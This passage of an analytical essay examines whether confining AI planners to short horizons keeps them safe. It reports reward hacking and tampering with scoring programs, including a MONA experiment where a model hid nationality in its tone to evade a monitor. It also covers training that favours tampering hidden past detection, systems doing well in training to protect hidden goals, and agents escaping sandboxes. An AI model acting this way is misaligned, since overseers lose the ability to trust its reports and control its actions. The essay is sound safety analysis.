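A short horizon isn't enough to calculate the right charge, even with a perfect model. Suppose a change in the temperature gap causes a cost at every step until the change fades. The total is about 67 times the first step's cost, but the first five steps add up to only about 4.9 times that cost, and the charge has to cover the rest.

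To set the charge, someone needs to know how long each change lasts and how much loss it causes in the other blocks, including losses to people whose pay the planner doesn't receive. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. At ε = 0.002, any charge above about 2.5 per exit would make the planner with H = 5 give up a2, although the true loss is 1,002. Where an action's benefits are closer to the losses it causes, a similar error could easily reverse the decision.

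If the charge applies to changes in an aggregate, we also need to know how the aggregate would have changed without the planner. In the hall example, a thermometer measures the combined effect of a hundred planners and the weather, so we can't tell from its reading how much to charge each planner.

### A slow supervisor

The last remedy is to put a planner with a longer horizon in charge of the short-horizon one, as in the two-level methods of the previous section. In the watchman example, the supervisor only has to compare 1 with 0.34 and tell the watchman to settle in a1. *A state aggregation approach to manufacturing systems having machine states* uses this method in factories.

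The supervisor can also influence planners through incentives, without choosing their rules. *Optimal and near-optimal incentive strategies in the hierarchical control of markov chains* (1985) studies one leader and several followers. The leader announces how rewards will depend on behaviour, and each follower does what is best for itself given what the others do. When the blocks are only weakly linked, the leader can compute nearly optimal incentives from the small aggregate model. These incentives account for the interaction between planners, which a separate charge for each planner might miss.

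A supervisor needs the pay and the leak for every rule a planner might follow, because an aggregate matrix measured in the past describes only the rules in use at the time. Weak links are difficult to measure because exits are rare. If the planner settles in a2, whose door has a probability of 0.0002, he leaves once in 5,000 steps on average. Estimating the leak to within roughly 10 percent takes about a hundred exits, or half a million steps in a2. Ortner's *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* examines how such estimation errors affect programs that learn from experience, and bounds the error separately for the chain each policy produces.

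The supervisor may itself connect the blocks. Abbad and Filar describe systems whose parts are nearly independent except when a central controller occasionally interferes. If the supervisor moves staff or money from one block to another, its decisions belong in the aggregate matrix.

The supervisor also needs a long enough horizon. In the example with the 1 percent gain, 0.02/ε steps were enough, but effects on other blocks can last for several times 1/ε. Abbad and Filar also analyse systems with two levels of weak links, where links of order ε join small groups into larger ones and links of order ε² join the larger groups. If ε = 0.02, changes between the small groups take on the order of 50 steps and changes between the large ones on the order of 2,500. A supervisor that plans a few hundred steps ahead can manage the small groups within one large group, but it may treat the other large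 groups much as the watchman treats room b.

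## The argument applied to AI planners

AI developers can choose what a system optimises and which parts of the world it can reach, so a safe rule about short horizons would be especially useful to them. The case for confining AI planners to short horizons has four premises.

1. The world has blocks with a usable short-run window.
2. A planner whose horizon fits inside that window gains little by modelling the rest of the world.
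3. A planner doesn't steer what it gains little by modelling.
4. What a planner doesn't steer stays unharmed.

If all four hold, an AI system with a short enough horizon does no harm outside its own block. This argument is a reconstruction that combines Simon and Ando's theorem with later proposals for short-sighted AI. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman similarly suggested that developers put more emphasis on powerful systems with short horizons. But they argue from the unpredictability of the distant future and don't mention Simon and Ando.

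### Blocks for software

Developers often build an AI agent's block, for example as a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other machines. Because the coupling covers every available action, an agent that can send email has a coupling close to 1 if a message to an outsider counts as leaving. Developers can lower ε by removing email access, but they can only close the exits they know about. Most software has undiscovered flaws, and an agent that is better at finding them has more ways out. The coupling therefore depends on the planner's abilities as well as on the sandbox, whereas the walls of Simon's building were the same for everyone.

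The time allowed also depends on how fast the agent acts. Suppose each action has at most a 0.0001 chance of reaching anything outside, and the operator accepts an error of 10 percent. The condition Hε ≤ η then allows 1,000 actions. An agent that acts once an hour uses them up in about six weeks, and one that acts once a second does so in about 17 minutes. A thousand copies of the faster agent together use them up in one second. If what escapes can copy itself, as a computer worm does, weakening the links helps even less, because the time until the escape matters grows only with log(1/ε).

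The planning horizon H also differs from the "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's figure is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model could finish tasks that take a person a day while choosing each step only for its immediate score (H = 1), provided the scores guide it well. And a program that searches a thousand moves ahead in a board game may fail at an office task that takes a person five minutes. We therefore can't tell from METR's measurements whether a system's planning horizon fits inside a short-run window.

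### What a planner gains by looking outside

The claim that a planner gains little by modelling the rest of the world is the best supported of the four. If rewards are bounded, the loss from using a local model is at most εH(H − 1) times the range of rewards, which is small when the coupling ε and the horizon H are both small. The guarantee becomes useless if a large enough reward lies outside the block, and an AI system's own score can be such a reward. The program that computes the score usually runs outside the environment in which the system does its task. Suppose honest work succeeds one time in ten, and an attempt to alter the scoring program succeeds one time in five. A planner whose model includes the scoring program can then double its expected score, even if it looks only two steps ahead.

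Barak and Edelman ask whether an AI system that plans years ahead would defeat people who use short-horizon systems. They count designing a bridge, winning a game of chess and picking stocks for next week as short-term goals, and setting a company's strategy for the next decade as a long-term one. People can judge a short-term product on its own merits, but they can't confidently assess a long-term strategy until it has been carried out. They argue that for AI to take control from humanity, powerful systems with long-term goals would have to exist and also be far more useful than any others in several key domains, because their human opponents would have powerful short-term systems.

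They doubt this because better information processing seems to help less at longer horizons. Elaborate weather models, for example, beat simple ones by a wide margin over days, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. They expect an AI engineer to be much more useful to a company than an AI chief executive.

Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later ran firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and men who became doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. The scores are weak evidence. Suppose success as an executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, and firms choose the top 0.1 percent of people by their total score. Those people would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each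 trait, even though every trait matters. The scores also provide no evidence about abilities far outside the human range.

Critics of the essay objected that the long run is more than noise. Processes run on many time scales, and the state a fast process settles into affects the slower ones. A planner can therefore decide which way to push a slow process, then work down through the faster ones to actions that would push it that way. The second half of the Simon–Ando theorem describes systems in which this is possible. Nobody can forecast which cubicle the watchman will be in at step 300, but the room totals follow a two-variable model, and he can double his long-run share of time in room b by waiting beside the door. Nobody can forecast the weather in Stockholm on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. Some slow quantities, such as wealth and technical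 knowledge, have also grown for a long time without settling, which leaves more room to plan for them.

Barak and Edelman could answer that the slow model is simple, so humans can use it too. That seems right, but someone has to build the model first. In an earlier example, estimating a single weak link took half a million steps, and the planner needs to estimate the leak for every rule it might follow. A system that could collect or process many more observations might have a large advantage, even if the finished model had only two variables. Whether long-horizon systems would dominate therefore depends on how hard the slow variables are to measure and influence, which the theorem doesn't address.

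Even if Barak and Edelman are right, they have shown only that people don't need long-horizon systems. They accept that short-horizon systems may carry many risks, and they don't claim that such systems stay inside their blocks.

### Training that lengthens horizons

The third premise, that a planner won't steer what it gains little by modelling, assumes that the planner's horizon stays where its developers put it. Barak and Edelman expect that there will be powerful systems trained on short-term objectives, partly because distant rewards give a weak training signal. If every action has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a learner reaches a reward 10 steps away 35 percent of the time, and one 50 steps away only 0.5 percent of the time. (Rewards for intermediate steps reduce this problem.)

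They add that short-term training will reliably produce a particular long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with, or causally related to, the training objective. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low reward today, and earn high rewards on later tasks. They think this worry is unfounded, because training maximises the reward for each task separately. Similarly, a language model could accept a few bad predictions at the start and repeat "blah" forever, which would make its later text very easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded only predictions of the next piece of human-written text.

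This reasoning fails if developers respond to tampering by judging results over longer periods. Suppose a company scores a coding system by what users report in the first hour after release, and the system learns to suppress complaints for an hour. A month later the company finds out and adds the case to the training data as a negative example. Training now favours systems that don't tamper, but it equally favours systems whose tampering stays hidden for more than a month. Hiding it that long requires a system to plan a month ahead, and each later discovery extends the horizon. In effect, training rewards planning over the longest delay after which someone still makes corrections, even if nobody wanted a long-horizon system.

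Defenders of short-horizon systems reply that tampering hurts the companies that use these systems. Companies already spend money to guard against dishonest employees and false accounts, and even a very capable system would find it hard to hide all its tampering. This makes a long series of unnoticed failures less likely. But a company that can remove the visible cases with a little more training may well stop there without checking whether the system has become honest or only better at hiding its tampering.

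Long-term goals might also arise without such corrections. A system that happened to acquire an unrelated long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, because doing well would keep training from changing the goal. Its scores would look the same as those of a system that cared only about the current task. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that a series of short training episodes could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals. They expect avoiding this to be easier than giving a system the right long-term goals.

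### Short-sighted learners that shift their own data

Experiments with very simple learners show how training can introduce an incentive beyond the horizon. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners whose outputs change the data they later see. A news recommender, for instance, can raise its accuracy by predicting its readers better or by changing who its readers are. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it.

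In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 now and loses 1 at the next step, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learner's discount factor was zero, so it should have ignored the next step and defected. A simple learning algorithm almost always defected, and so passed the test.

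Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the selection process compared them after their earlier moves had affected their rewards, so in this respect it acted like a second planner with a longer horizon.

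Cooperation also arose without a longer horizon in an outer process. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, even though it had a discount factor of zero and no selection process around it. Such a learner tends to repeat its moves, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It can therefore attribute to its present move a reward that resulted from its previous move.

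In another test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best prediction was zero for each, but a prediction above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Programs given simple training again passed this test, while population-based training often led programs to make worse predictions now in return for easier ones later.

One remedy was to rotate the learners through several copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited the next one to arrive. This "context swapping" brought the unwanted behaviour close to its original level in both tests, although ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. The remedy resembles the resets discussed earlier, except that it moves the learner out of the altered environment instead of restoring the environment.

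Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests also changed faster and further. This pattern appeared only at accuracies above 60 percent; below that, the recommenders with population-based training caused less change than the ordinary ones. Context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

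The tests are tiny, and their designers built in the incentives they wanted to study. They still show that setting a discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, so the third premise has to cover the whole training process as well as the planner it produces.

### Short steps with far-sighted approval

A later method tries to keep the whole training process short-sighted while still producing useful long-range behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aimed to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers wouldn't want. They distinguish bad single actions from multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are jointly necessary. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises only

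immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also adds the rewards that actually follow, so it can strengthen an early action because of what the action made possible.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the difference in terms of *control incentives*, which an agent has over a quantity if it could increase its reward by controlling that quantity. In their model, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent control incentives over all later states and rewards. MONA limits them to the next state and the immediate reward and approval.

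The researchers compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It got a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program could influence how the model wrote its tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the experiment less like real training.

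In the second environment, a language model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made its decision from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow 70 percent of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, and it rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA achieved about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its performance.

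The third, *Camera Dropbox*, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in two. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so pushing in a second box always raises the total reward. An agent that planned one step at a time with perfect approval pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it began to block the camera. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without hacking.

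*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates for neural-network agents from the MONA team's released data and adds a small pilot in which a trained program supplies the approval. The program estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour and the probability that it belongs to hacking, and the reward is the difference between the two.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
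|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

In Heath's pilot, the agent with a learned overseer avoided hacking mainly because it seldom achieved anything. Its best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the pilot doesn't show whether a well-trained agent would find a way around a learned overseer.

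MONA supports the third premise in a limited form, since agents with little to gain from later steps didn't learn to set up later rewards. But the overseer's approval serves the same purpose as the number that the slow planner passed to the planner in room a. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true future value under the best policy, an agent that plans one step at a time behaves optimally over the whole task. The overseer now does the long-range planning, and if it ignores other blocks, it will approve actions that harm them.

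The overseer also has to predict consequences instead of observing them. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished each task, and the result was used as the approval. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the fixed copy responded to these signals. At the extreme, an overseer that lets every plan run to the end and rewards the outcome is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. In Ando and Simon's terms, feedback from outcomes restores the slow links that the short horizon had removed.

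David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent trained with it may still seek high approval by bad means within a single step. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. MONA's developers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, partly because it also keeps agents from learning good strategies that their overseers don't understand.

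### Setting the time limit

A rule that confines planners to short horizons must specify how long the horizon can be, but *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post about preventing deception by AI systems, argues that nobody knows how to estimate this limit. If the limit is too low, the system may be too weak to compete with others, and if it is too high, the system may be able to deceive. Even with a good limit, the system may have far-sighted incentives in some situations, for instance when it is unsure which of several possible moments it is in.

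If every exit and its probability were known, the short-run window could suggest a maximum horizon, such as the 1,000 actions in the sandbox example. But the window limits only prediction errors, and a harmful plan can be much shorter. Both of MONA's language-model environments had only two steps, and ordinary training produced reward hacking in both. A 1,000-step horizon would leave plenty of room for reward hacking, even with an accurate local model. The window also doesn't set a minimum horizon, because how far ahead a system must plan to be useful depends on its task.

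Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than the smallest step in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so one step may be a single word or a long computer program. This limit is based on harm, which is closer to what we want than the prediction error used to set the window. But it requires estimating how much an agent can do in one step, and they accept that the right size is uncertain for systems far more capable than humans.

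Shorter horizons aren't always safer or less effective. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that plans one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that plans two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent takes the better path by luck. An agent can also take the first step of a long hack by accident, because that step happens to pay well, and then find the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such hacks, but this possibility stops them from proving that a given horizon rules out a given class of hacks.

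The LCDT post removes links according to what they lead to, so it needs no time limit. An agent that follows this theory chooses as if its actions had no effect on any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. It therefore has no reason to deceive anyone, even one step ahead. This severely limits the agent, which can't even ask a person to open a door, and the post proposes using it mainly to simulate other decision-makers. The method also requires a correct list of which parts of the world are agents, much as the Simon–Ando theorem requires a correct division into blocks.

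Like a local model, this theory has the planner ignore links that still exist in the world. If the agent's actions do influence people, the agent will ignore the harm as well as the opportunity.

### Effects that nobody steered

The fourth premise, that what a planner doesn't steer stays unharmed, is the weakest. The watchman had no interest in room b when he settled beside the door, yet he spent most of his time there. The heating planner's small effects accumulated over many short episodes. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' preferences may still change them incidentally, and it has no incentive to preserve them. In their simulated news service, the mix of readers typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Selection between recommenders sped this up, but the effect was there from the start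 because every recommendation influenced who came back.

A task with clear limits can also have effects far outside them. Suppose an agent has one hour to solve a hacking exercise and leaves its sandbox to find out how the exercise is scored. If it crashes another company's servers on the way, that company's customers lose service, although the agent was never trying to affect them.
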